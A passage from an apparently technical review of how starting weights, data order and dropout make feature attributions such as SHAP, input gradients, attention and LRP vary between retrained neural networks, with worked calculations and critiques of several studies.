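Strong correlation between two features does not make their ranking unstable if one is clearly more important. The clearest evidence comes from Caraker and colleagues' experiments with boosted trees. The features worst perimeter and worst area had a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal average SHAP values (0.94 and 0.90), and their ranking flipped 48% of the time. In artificial credit data, income and credit score also had a correlation of 0.98, but one was clearly more important, and their ranking never flipped in 25 models.

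The breast cancer data contain a similar contrast. Mean area and mean concave points (a measure of indentations in the outline of a nucleus) had a correlation of 0.82 but differed in importance, and their flip rate was only 2%.

These results should apply to networks that have trained for long enough, because how often any ranking flips still depends on the size of the average gap relative to its variation. But a dense network learns the difference between correlated inputs slowly, even when one input really is more important.

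In the linear model used earlier, with no sampling noise, suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and true coefficients of 1 and 0.5. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the starting difference between their weights has a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds, 46% of networks would still rank the weaker input first after 100 steps, but only 4% would after 1,000. Unequal importance therefore stabilises the ranking only once the network has trained long enough to learn which input matters more.

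## Experiments that separate initialisation from other randomness

In the breast cancer and ocean temperature experiments, the seed may have controlled more than the starting weights. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, researchers must give them their own seed and vary it while everything else stays the same. Woerl and colleagues ran part of such an experiment on the attributions of image classifiers. More complete versions exist, but they measure other outcomes, such as accuracy and fairness.

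### Two seeds and three sets of runs

The full design uses one fixed dataset and separate seeds for the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Researchers vary both seeds in one set of runs, only the starting weights in another, and only the data order in a third. Dropout and random image crops need fixed seeds, or they add variation to all three sets.

The variance of an attribution over all combinations of the initialisation seed and the data-order seed is S + O + C, where S is due to the starting weights alone, O is due to the data order alone, and C depends on the particular combination of the two.

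| What varies | Average variance |
|---|---|
| Both seeds | S + O + C |
| Starting weights only | S + C |
| Data order only | O + C |

C can be large even when S and O are zero. Suppose each seed has two equally likely values, and x₁ ranks above x₂ only when the values match. Changing either seed then always reverses the ranking, but knowing the value of only one seed doesn't help predict which feature ranks higher. Varying one seed at a time would make each seem responsible for all the variation.

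An experiment that fixes the starting weights and measures how much the variance falls estimates S. An experiment that varies only the starting weights estimates S + C, which can be much larger. Both are reasonable measures of the effect of initialisation.

Small datasets allow a simpler design, because each training step can use all the data, which removes batch order as a source of randomness. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), a study of SHAP rankings in biological data, used this design, so only the starting weights and dropout differed between runs. Switching off dropout as well would have isolated the starting weights.

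### Thirty image classifiers

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 ResNet18 classifiers on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, using Kaiming initialisation. The networks had similar validation accuracies, from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each image, they calculated the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean map and ‖σ‖ is the length of the standard deviation map.

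The SNR also indicates how similar two networks' maps are. For two independently trained networks, the average inner product of their maps is ‖μ‖², and the average squared length of one map is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². The ratio of the two is

SNR² / (1 + SNR²),

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common. The last column of the table gives this ratio, calculated from the average SNR.

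| Method | SNR, CIFAR-10 | SNR, Imagenette | Similarity of two networks, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 0.85 |

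DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with the same unit's activation on a reference input. SmoothGrad averages attributions over noisy copies of the image, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies. GradCAM combines the feature maps of one layer into a heatmap, weighting each by its influence on the class score.

For input gradients, the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the part they had in common. The SNR differed between classes, but Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the quality of a prediction and its SNR, so a confident, correct prediction did not indicate a stable attribution map. In some hand-picked examples, such as a photograph of a golf ball, the area one network highlighted barely overlapped with the area highlighted in the mean map.

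GradCAM's advantage comes partly from its design. The top layer of ResNet18 divides a 128 × 128 image into a grid of only 4 × 4 cells, so its heatmaps cannot differ in finer details. Standard GradCAM also replaces negative values with zero, so random maps no longer average to zero. After this step, Gaussian noise with mean zero has an SNR of 0.68, even though the maps share no information. The top-layer score of 2.36 is still well above that level, but the comparison with signed methods overstates GradCAM's lead.

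The bias is smaller for signed methods. The mean of 30 unrelated maps isn't exactly zero, so pure noise would have an SNR of about 0.18. Correcting for this lowers the SNR of input gradients from 0.59 to about 0.56 and that of SHAP from 0.39 to about 0.34. Some of the variation in SHAP and LIME may also be explainer noise, because both usually rely on random samples, but Woerl and colleagues treat every attribution method as deterministic.

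### Fixing the starting weights

To separate initialisation from the randomness of training, Woerl and colleagues trained another set of ResNet18 networks that all started with the same weights. These networks had an average SNR of 0.830, compared with 0.694 for networks with different starting weights, but their maps still highlighted different parts of the same image.

If the starting weights had caused all the variation, fixing them would have produced identical maps and an infinite SNR. The actual increase implies that S, the part due to the starting weights alone, was only about 12% of the variance. To see this, set the total variance to 1, which makes the squared length of the mean map 0.694², or 0.48. Fixing the starting weights removes S from the variance. It also adds S to the squared length of the mean map on average, because whatever those particular weights always produce now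 appears in every run. The new SNR therefore satisfies

(0.48 + S) / (1 − S) = 0.830²,

which gives S = 0.12. A simpler calculation that ignores the change in the mean map would put the reduction in variance at 30%. In terms of similarity, two networks with the same starting weights score about 0.41, and two with different ones score about 0.33.

The other 88% is O + C, so the data order may contribute much of it only in combination with the starting weights. Separating O from C would require the reverse experiment, with the same data order in every run and different starting weights, which Woerl and colleagues do not report.

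Even the 12% is uncertain. It comes from one set of fixed starting weights, and another set might have given a different SNR. The baseline was also 0.694 in this comparison but 0.589 in the main experiment, with the same architecture and attribution method. That difference is almost as large as the effect of fixing the starting weights, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The training method also matters. When Woerl and colleagues replaced Adam and its fast learning-rate schedule with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the SNR was 0.79. They call this similar to the original result and conclude that fast training did not cause the noise, which is reasonable because the SNR stayed below 1. But the similarity between two networks rose from 0.26 to 0.38, a larger change than fixing the starting weights produced.

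### Width, depth and nonlinearity

To test the effect of architecture, Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, and tested networks with and without ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region). They trained 20 networks for each combination.

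The SNR grew roughly with the square root of the network's width, so doubling it takes about four times as many filters. Woerl and colleagues suggest that this is because a wider network averages over more paths from input to output. Since extra width doesn't reduce the initial noise under Kaiming initialisation, the benefit must come mostly from training.

Adding layers lowered the SNR in these small networks. In larger networks, the effect of depth depended on the attribution method. On CIFAR-10, ResNet101 had a lower SNR than ResNet18 for input gradients (0.44 versus 0.56), the same SNR for integrated gradients (0.74) and a higher SNR for SmoothGrad (0.88 versus 0.79). A deeper network can therefore have noisier gradients at single points but equally stable averages over many points.

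Nonlinearity had the clearest effect. Adding either ReLU or max-pooling sharply reduced the SNR. The simplest networks without nonlinearity had by far the highest SNR, but it still improved with width, which suggests that some noise remained. Woerl and colleagues attribute the remaining noise to imperfect optimisation. This fits the theory for linear models, where differences between the weights of neighbouring pixels shrink slowly because the pixels are strongly correlated.

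The type of normalisation made little difference. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch, had an SNR of 0.694, compared with 0.702 for instance normalisation, which uses each image separately. Woerl and colleagues also trained VGG19 networks with a smooth activation, softplus, on Imagenette and found that the noise persisted. But they trained their VGG19 networks with ReLU on a different dataset, so this test cannot measure how much the activation's smoothness matters.

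### Gradients before and after training

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* reports that initialisation has little effect on trained input gradients, which seems to contradict these results. This finding comes from comparing each pixel's gradient before and after training on four image classification benchmarks, not on the paper's artificial two-block images. After training, the gradients were at least ten times larger and uncorrelated with their original values.

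The comparison does rule out the explanation that gradients are noisy because much of the initial gradient survives unchanged. If the trained gradient were the initial gradient plus an independent part, and ten times larger than the initial one, the initial part would make up only 1% of its variance. The training settings would also have erased most simple traces of the starting weights. If two inputs to a dense layer were identical, those settings would shrink the initial difference between their weights to about 3% of its original size after 40 epochs on CIFAR-10.

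But a final gradient can depend on the starting weights without resembling the initial gradient. In the linear network with two copied inputs, the gap between the inputs' coefficients is Σ v_i D_i, where the v_i are the trained output weights and the D_i are initial differences that training leaves unchanged. If training gives the output weights values unrelated to their old ones, the gaps before and after training are uncorrelated. The D_i still determine which input ends up with the larger coefficient, and without them the final gap would be zero.

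Testing whether the starting weights matter requires comparing several trained networks, as Woerl and colleagues did. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* instead compared networks with their untrained versions. The paper concluded that gradients highlight uninformative pixels because useful features appear in the same places in other images. When the informative block was always at the top, the gradients stopped highlighting the uninformative block.

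An error of this kind comes from the dataset, so it would appear in every retrained network. It would count as signal in the SNR, and averaging over networks would not remove it. The two studies are compatible because one concerns an error that all the networks share, while the other measures differences between networks.

### Very small changes to the starting weights

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares pairs of networks trained with the same seed, except that a single weight in one of them was multiplied by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test predictions on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. In short training runs, the altered weight caused much less disagreement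 than a new seed.

The same researchers found that changing only the starting weights, only the data order or only the random image alterations produced about as much variation as changing everything. In the notation above, S + C and O + C are both close to S + O + C, so S and O must both be small and C must account for nearly all the variation. Neither seed has a consistent effect of its own, but changing either one produces a different network.

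This could explain why fixing the starting weights made so little difference to the attribution maps. If small changes grow during training, a different batch order is enough to make networks with identical starting weights diverge. The missing reverse experiment, fixing the data order and varying the starting weights, would then also increase SNR only modestly.

However, the experiment with the altered weight measured predictions, not attributions. The Imagenette classifiers show that two networks can agree on 95% of their predictions and still have very different attributions. Attributions might also become sensitive to small changes earlier or later in training than predictions do. This could be tested by comparing the attribution maps of networks with and without the altered weight at regular intervals during training.

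Showing that attributions change with the starting weights does not establish whether the features' initial weights predict their ranking. If training is so sensitive that multiplying one weight by 1.001 can reverse the order of two features, the starting weights affect the order, but nobody could predict it from the features' initial weights. In the theory of competing features, such a prediction would usually be right, because the feature with the larger initial alignment usually wins.

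### Starting weights and data order in other experiments

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports fine-tuning language models with every combination of a set of starting weights for the final layer and a set of data orders. On average, fixing either the starting weights or the data order reduced the standard deviation of validation performance only slightly. This again points to a large C, because performance is hard to predict from either one alone.

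The two sources of randomness also had similar effects in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which measured accuracy on data unlike the training data. This accuracy often varied by at least 10 percentage points when only the starting weights or only the data order changed, and by more than 90 points in the most extreme case. These differences did not show up in accuracy on data like the training data.

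In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), data order affected fairness scores far more than starting weights did. The researchers trained 50 networks in each of three sets of runs and compared error rates between groups of people after 300 epochs. The scores were nearly the same across networks with different starting weights when the data order was fixed, but varied widely when the starting weights were fixed and the order changed.

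Within a single run, the fairness scores also changed from one epoch to the next by about as much as they differed between runs. The most likely explanation is that recent batches temporarily push a network towards one group or another. Networks with the same data order receive the same pushes at the same time, so their scores move together. If attributions behave this way, a researcher could detect much of the instability by comparing saved copies of one network from several late epochs, without retraining it.

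Language models trained from scratch show a similar but weaker pattern. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that, in models with 160 million parameters, the kinds of training text that contributed most to learning were highly consistent across different starting weights. They may have been somewhat more sensitive to data order. The paper measures attribution to training examples, not to input features.

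These experiments show that the relative importance of the starting weights depends on the outcome measured. A group error rate averages over many predictions, so it can stay the same while individual predictions change. Global attributions may likewise stay the same while local attributions change, so results for one may not hold for the other.

### Attention dropout in the SIFT paper

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) ranks several sources of randomness by size but does not measure feature attributions. It studies detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. One detector, called "attribution-consistency", scores how stable the model's attention is from one step of the text to the next and compares the score with a learned threshold.

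Their measure is how often a detector changes its verdict after an alteration that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing the reasoning. They retrained the detectors while varying one source of randomness at a time and recorded the increase in this rate:

| Source varied | Attribution-consistency detector | SIFT detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention dropout | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Starting weights | 0.082 | 0.028 |
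| Data order | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Attention temperature | 0.041 | 0.014 |

Dropout had the largest effect on both detectors, followed by the starting weights. The table gives no margins of error, so the difference between 0.098 and 0.082 may be due to chance. Attention temperature, which controls how sharply a model concentrates its attention, is normally a fixed setting that doesn't change with the seed.

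The figures are also difficult to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Mohammad and colleagues present them as explaining the rate at which verdicts differ between seeds, which is 0.232 for the attribution-consistency detector and 0.028 for SIFT. But the columns add up to 0.282 and 0.102, the overall rates of changed verdicts, which include the effect of the alterations themselves. For SIFT, the figure for dropout alone is larger than the between-seed rate of 0.028.

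It is also unclear what varying the starting weights means for the attribution-consistency detector, since the paper describes only a score and a threshold. According to the abstract, random seeds account for over 80% of detector instability, but this holds for only one of the six detectors. For the others, the share is 30% or less. Dropout needs its own seed in attribution research, because varying only the starting weights and the data order could miss a third source of randomness of similar size.

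### Comparing Kaiming and Xavier directly

None of these experiments compares the variance of attributions under Kaiming and Xavier initialisation. Woerl and colleagues used Kaiming initialisation for their main ResNet18 experiment and did not vary the scale of the starting weights. Das and colleagues did vary the scale, but measured accuracy. Comparing results from separate papers would not help, because the datasets, architectures and training methods differ too much.

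A direct test could train a small dense network on one fixed dataset containing two pairs of equally useful inputs, one pair of exact copies and one with a correlation of 0.99. For each starting seed, the researchers would draw one set of Gaussian random numbers and multiply it by the standard deviation that each scheme prescribes. The starting weights would then differ between schemes only in scale, so differences in attributions between schemes could not come from different random draws. The researchers would also train from each set of starting weights with several data orders, so that they could estimate S, O and C separately.

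The network should have no normalisation layers at first. With batch normalisation, multiplying all of a layer's incoming weights by a constant barely changes its output, which would hide much of the difference between the schemes. The scale would still affect how quickly the weights change direction. Since the scale affects learning speed in any network, the researchers should compare the schemes both after the same number of steps and at the same training loss.

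The number of runs needed depends on the size of the expected difference. For exact copies, the linear theory predicts that the gap between the two inputs varies twice as much under Kaiming as under Xavier, and fewer than 20 starting seeds per scheme would give an 80% chance of detecting this. For a correlation of 0.99 after 1,000 steps, the predicted standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.18. Detecting that difference would take about 200 seeds per scheme, or fewer if using the same random numbers makes the results more comparable. Either version is practical because networks this small train in seconds or minutes.

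The same experiment could show whether the starting weights choose the winner or merely disturb the training. After training a network, the researchers would swap the two inputs' columns in the original starting weights and train again with the same data and batch order. For exact copies, the attributions must swap too. For inputs with a correlation of 0.99, the result is open:

- If the ranking reverses in nearly every pair of runs, the initial weights of the two inputs decide which one wins.
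- If it almost never reverses, the data decide.
- If it reverses about half the time, the initial weights do not reliably favour either input, and the ranking depends on small changes that grow during training.

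## Retraining studies on images and text

Most retraining studies on images and text change the whole seed at once, so they can measure how much attributions vary but not why. Some train from random weights, while others fine-tune a network already trained on a large general dataset. Fine-tuned runs share nearly all their starting weights, so these studies vary the initialisation much less than those that start from random weights.

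### Telling networks apart by their attribution maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, tested whether a simple classifier could tell which of two trained networks had produced an attribution map. They computed both networks' maps for a set of test images and trained a logistic regression to identify the source of each map. If its accuracy is M, then

consistency = 1 − average of 2|M − 0.5|,

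where the average covers all the pairs of networks compared. Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. A consistency of 33% means that it is right about 83% of the time.

They applied this measure to models trained on the MNIST digits, changing either the seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate. One of the models was a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel method that predicts from the similarity between examples. The table gives the consistency of the SHAP maps:

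| Model | New seed | New data order | New dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 94% | 96% | not applicable |
| Dense network | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| Convolutional network | 6% | 5% | 9% |
| ResNet18 | 0% | 0% | not applicable |

The SVM's training problem is convex, so fixed data give a single best solution regardless of the seed or the order of the examples. As with least squares, the attributions can still change if the training sample changes.

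Changing only the data order made the networks' attribution maps about as easy to tell apart as changing the seed did. The maps can therefore differ even when the starting weights are the same, which agrees with the experiments that varied data order and starting weights separately. The results in the seed column also do not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

Consistency can be near zero even when two networks produce almost identical maps. If the only difference is that one network always gives a corner pixel a score of 0.001 instead of 0, the classifier can use that pixel to identify which network produced each map, so the consistency is 0. Consistency can also be 1 when the networks disagree on every image. Suppose one network highlights the left stroke in half of the digits and the right stroke in the other half, while the second network does the reverse. Both produce the same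 mixture of maps, so the classifier can only guess which network a map came from.

Explainer noise is unlikely to have caused the low scores. Noise that affects every network alike would not help a classifier identify which network produced a map, yet the SVM scored 94% with the same attribution method.

Watson and colleagues also calculated two standard measures of how well attributions describe the model they come from. Both correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). Checking the attributions of one trained network therefore gives little indication of whether retraining would change them.

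### Attention in early text classifiers

Early studies of text relied mainly on attention. In the classifiers they used, a convolutional or recurrent network turns each word into a vector. An attention layer then gives the vectors weights that add up to 1 and passes their weighted average to the output layer. Researchers often read a word's attention weight as a measure of its importance.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained such classifiers with ten seeds per dataset and repeated some of the tests with 100. They report that, on average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. This figure is probably the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between the top 20% of words in two models. If so, two lists of equal length shared 57–75% of their words. Two random lists would share 20%, a distance of 89%.

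The instability varied widely between datasets. Attention changed least on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences averaging 19 words. It changed most on the Diabetes dataset, where the classifier uses hospital discharge summaries averaging 1,858 words to predict whether the patient has diabetes. Input gradients also changed less on SST than on Diabetes. LIME explanations changed with the seed on the two datasets where Madhyastha and Jain tested them, so the instability was not specific to attention.

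Wiegreffe and Pinter found a similar contrast between SST and Diabetes using eight recurrent networks in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They were responding to Jain and Wallace, who had argued that attention cannot explain a prediction because very different attention weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted to know how much attention varies between ordinary training runs so that they could judge how unusual those alternative weights were.

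On SST, attention was surprisingly stable across the eight seeds. On Diabetes, it varied so much for patients without the diagnosis that the paper calls the weights "relatively arbitrary". One possible reason is that a summary can contain a few words that clearly indicate diabetes, but rarely any that rule it out. The two studies are not fully independent, because both used models and data from Jain and Wallace.

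Attention can be stable without being important to the model. It was more stable on SST than on Diabetes, but the model hardly needed it on SST. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the attention layer to give every word the same weight, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 on SST but from 0.78 to 0.71 on Diabetes.

Attention is a weak substitute for feature attribution for other reasons. In a recurrent network, the vector for "bad" contains information about neighbouring words such as "not", so the attention weight on that vector does not measure the importance of "bad" alone. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Jain and Wallace found that attention correlated only weakly with input gradients and with the effect of removing each word, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept.

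Neither study can attribute the variation to initialisation. Madhyastha and Jain list the starting weights, the sampling of training examples and dropout as sources of randomness, but do not separate their effects. They also started every model with the same pretrained word vectors, so the seed did not control all the starting weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their models had different initialisation seeds, but not whether the data order stayed the same.

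### What fine-tuned networks have in common

Fine-tuning usually starts from the pretrained weights and replaces the output layer with a new one for the task. The seed then sets the new layer's starting weights, the data order and dropout, while the other weights start at their pretrained values. In DenseNet-121, an image classifier with about 7 million weights, a new output layer for two classes has about 2,000 weights, or 0.03% of the total.

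Such a small random layer can still affect the rest of the network. Suppose the pretrained part turns an input into a vector h, and the output layer calculates the score w·h. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is the prediction error multiplied by w. Two runs with different random values of w therefore push the pretrained weights in different directions from the first step. If researchers freeze the pretrained part, the vectors stay the same in every run and only the output layer differs.

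Pretraining can also make attributions agree across runs for a reason unrelated to the new task. If two inputs carry the same information, the pretrained network may already rely more on one of them, and every fine-tuned copy starts with that imbalance. For example, if a dense layer receives two copies of an input, the differences between their weights would be the same at the start of every fine-tuning run. The runs could then rank the two copies the same way because of the random weights used to start pretraining.

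Researchers would have to repeat the pretraining with different seeds to detect this. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network many times cannot reveal it, or show how Kaiming or Xavier initialisation of the whole network affects attributions.

### Fine-tuned image networks

The chest X-ray experiment in *Agree to Disagree* shows that attributions can differ even when networks share almost all their starting weights. Watson and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid. When they changed the seed, the average consistency of the SHAP maps was 33%. For integrated gradients, the average was 20% with a new seed and 12% with a new data order.

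The maps differed not only in the background but also in the lungs and heart, which matter for the diagnosis.

The abstract compares this 33% with 94% for kernel methods, but the 94% comes from the SVM trained on digits. On the same digits, the single networks scored between 0% and 7%, so the gap on the same data is wider than the one in the abstract. The paper also describes the sample behind the 33% both as six comparisons and as six networks.

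Either pretraining or image size could explain the higher consistency on X-rays. X-rays contain far more pixels than MNIST digits, which may make it harder for a logistic regression to learn which network produced a map, and this difficulty alone would raise the consistency score. A fair test of pretraining would compare pretrained and randomly initialised networks on the same images.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, report much more stable results, but for a different quantity. Their method, OSCAR, looks for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, almost all the blond people in the training photographs were women, so a network could predict hair colour partly from gender. The method has three steps:

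1. Train one network to predict hair colour from the biased photographs, a second to predict it from a more balanced set, and a third to predict gender.
2. Divide each network's attribution maps into blocks, rank the blocks within each image, and take each block's median rank over 1,000 test images.
3. Remove from the first and third rankings what the second can explain, and correlate what remains.

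A high correlation suggests that the biased network relies on the same parts of the image as the gender network. With blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3, another image classifier.

Achara and colleagues then trained each model with 100 seeds and found that these correlations remained highly stable. They obtained similar results with a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. For some networks, stability depended on the attribution method. VGG16 gave more stable correlations with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a relevance score backwards through the network, than with GradCAM. The reverse was true for MobileNetV3.

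Several features of the method reduce random variation. Averaging within blocks smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels, ranking removes differences in scale, and the median over 1,000 images removes much of the variation in single maps. GradCAM's coarse heatmaps also help, because each cell of ResNet50's last feature map covers 32 × 32 pixels, or four blocks, and the scores of those blocks tend to move together.

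The result is therefore compatible with unstable individual maps. Achara and colleagues say that such maps can vary with the data order and starting weights, but they do not measure this variation or report how much one network's ranking changes between seeds. The correlation is an indirect guide to that change, because removing the influence of the balanced network's ranking from the other two rankings introduces its random variation into both, which can make them look more alike.

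Initialisation could vary little in this experiment because all the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The stable correlations therefore do not show that networks trained from random weights would agree, even about whole regions.

### One hundred equally accurate language models

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, largely rule out the possibility that attributions differ between seeds only because some training runs produce worse models. They trained CamemBERT, a pretrained French language model, to classify newspaper articles as information or opinion. They did 200 runs with different seeds and kept the 100 most accurate models, the best and worst of which did not differ significantly on the test set. They then compared explanations only for articles that all 100 models classified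 the same way.

Bogaert and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested four explanation methods on text but used only two seeds. They say it also did not check whether the two models were equally accurate.

They used LRP to give each word one relevance score and measured stability by correlating each model's scores with the average scores of other models. They had previously used an SNR, defined as the variance of the mean scores across words divided by the average variance of each word's score across models. This ratio can stay the same when the ranking changes. For example, suppose two models give a pair of words the scores (2, 3) and (0, 1). The mean scores are 1 and 2, and every score is 1 away from its word's mean. The same is true if the models give (2, 1) and (0, 3), so the SNR is unchanged, but the models now rank the words in opposite orders. The correlation with the mean differs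 between the two cases.

The correlations varied widely between seeds. They were generally higher when the pretrained part was frozen and only the classification layers were trained than when all the weights were fine-tuned. For one 51-word article, the researchers listed the seven most relevant words for each model. With the pretrained part frozen, all 100 lists came from the same ten words, so any two lists shared at least four. With full fine-tuning, most of the words in the article appeared on at least one list.

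This fits the idea that much of the variation comes from different runs changing the pretrained weights in different ways. But the published comparison covers only one short and one long article. Limiting the analysis to articles that all the models agree on may also favour easy cases and make explanations look more stable than they are overall.

The design cannot separate initialisation from other randomness, because the seed controlled the new layers' starting weights, the order of the articles and dropout.

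### Retraining compared with added noise

Caraker and colleagues ran a smaller test on DistilBERT, a compact pretrained English language model. They measured the importance of each token (a word or part of a word) by the average attention it received across all layers. They then counted how often neighbouring tokens changed order, and called a pair unstable if it flipped more than 10% of the time.

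| What changed between models | Number of models | Unstable pairs | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed, 1 epoch | 5 | 14.5% | 0.956 |
| Fine-tuning seed, 3 epochs | 5 | 14.5% | 0.965 |
| Random noise in the attention weights | 10 | 88% | 0.637 |

The five fine-tuned models learned to classify film reviews from 2,000 examples. A pair counted as unstable if even one model ordered it differently, so all five gave the same order for the remaining 85.5% of pairs. This does not prove that those pairs are stable, because if a pair's order reverses in 10% of all possible runs, five runs will all show the usual order 59% of the time.

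Caraker and colleagues argue that the cause is structural rather than too little training, because the figures were identical after one and three epochs. The evidence is thin, because the test used only ten sentences and five seeds. It is also unclear how they calculated the flip rate, since they report 60% for "particularly" and "sharp", but the minority among five models can be at most 40%.

The most important words can change even when the mean rank correlation is 0.96. In another experiment, 50 boosted-tree models trained on newsgroup posts had a mean rank correlation of 0.905, yet the most important word was unstable in 60% of the posts.

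Caraker and colleagues obtained the 88% figure by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the trainable weights of the original DistilBERT's attention layers. They did not train the altered models afterwards, so the figure does not measure the effect of retraining. The noise was also far larger than the changes that fine-tuning makes. One epoch of fine-tuning took 125 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, and the AdamW optimiser usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. A typical weight would therefore have moved by at most 0.0025, an eighth of the noise's standard deviation.

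The paper describes the noisy models as representing the full set of equally good models, but reports no accuracy for them. The original DistilBERT was not trained to classify reviews, so it had no accuracy on that task for the noise to preserve. Random changes to a network's weights usually include many that training would never produce.

Added noise also poorly predicted which word pairs would flip under fine-tuning. The order of "particularly" and "sharp" flipped only 10% of the time under added noise, but 60% under fine-tuning.

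Even the fine-tuning result is only indirect evidence about feature attributions, because the average attention a token receives does not depend on which class the model predicts or measure how much the token changed the score for that class. Caraker and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that attention weights are not SHAP values. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, as in the other fine-tuning experiments, and the design does not separate the effect of the new output layer's starting weights from the effects of data order or dropout.

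## Retraining studies on tabular and biological data

Two studies of neural networks trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data reach almost opposite conclusions. Caraker and colleagues counted 87% of feature pairs as unstable, but *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) found the same explanation for every retrained network. One reason may be that Bensmail kept the training data fixed, whereas Caraker and colleagues probably trained each network on a different set of patients. The studies also measured agreement differently, and the same networks can look stable on one measure and unstable on another.

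### One explanation or several

Bensmail's method is to train one type of model many times on the same data and check whether the explanations fall into distinct groups. Each trained model gets a list of global SHAP attributions, rescaled so that only their relative sizes matter. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the lists into groups. To choose the number of groups, Bensmail uses the silhouette score. For each list, this compares a, the average distance to the other lists in its group, with b, the average distance to the lists in the nearest other group:

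(b − a) / max(a, b).

An average score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covers logistic regression and random forests but not neural networks, with 1,000 runs per data split. Logistic regression on the breast cancer data produced two or three groups of explanations in all ten splits. These groups came from the strength of the L2 penalty, which Bensmail varied by a factor of 10,000 across runs, and not from the seeds, because the solver was deterministic. With a fixed penalty, the runs in each split gave a single explanation. The random forests' settings also varied between runs, so their results don't isolate the effect of the seed either.

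It is also doubtful that the logistic regression groups are separate. Bensmail describes the explanations as lying along a smooth curve, and k-means will divide a curve into groups even if it has no gaps. Points spaced evenly along a straight line would have a silhouette score of about 0.63 if split into two groups and 0.59 if split into three. In the split that Bensmail examines most closely, the scores were 0.608 and 0.566. The procedure also considered only two to eight groups, and reported a single group only when the explanations were nearly identical.

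A revised version from February 2026 adds neural networks, with 200 training runs per split. The networks formed one group on the breast cancer data and two on Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. The smaller Adult group contained roughly 34–41% of the runs, judging by the reported entropy of the group sizes. The two groups differed most clearly in how they used capital gains. For one person, a network from each group predicted a 0.500 probability of high income, but capital gains counted strongly against high income in one network and only weakly in the other.

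Bensmail compared the groups' average explanations across five data splits and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.90, with a minimum of 0.824. This suggests that the average patterns recur, but averages over many networks could recur even if the two groups were halves of one continuous spread. Each new seed changed the starting weights, batch order and dropout together, so the experiment does not show which of them determined a network's group.

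### Similar scores with different top features

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It can be high even when two models have no top features in common. Suppose two credit models give these global attributions:

| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 9 |
| Debt | 11 | 8 |
| Age | 10 | 7 |
| Savings | 9 | 12 |
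| Loan size | 8 | 11 |
| Years in job | 7 | 10 |

The sum of the products is 532 and each vector has a squared length of 559, so the cosine similarity is 532/559, or 0.95. Yet model A's three most important features are model B's three least important, and Spearman's rank correlation is −0.54.

The cosine similarity is high because all the scores are positive and close to their average of 9.5. Subtracting 9.5 from every score removes this shared part and lowers the cosine similarity to −0.54 as well. Global attributions are never negative, so they always have some shared part. Networks with similar attribution vectors can therefore give many different feature rankings, especially on the breast cancer data, which has many correlated features.

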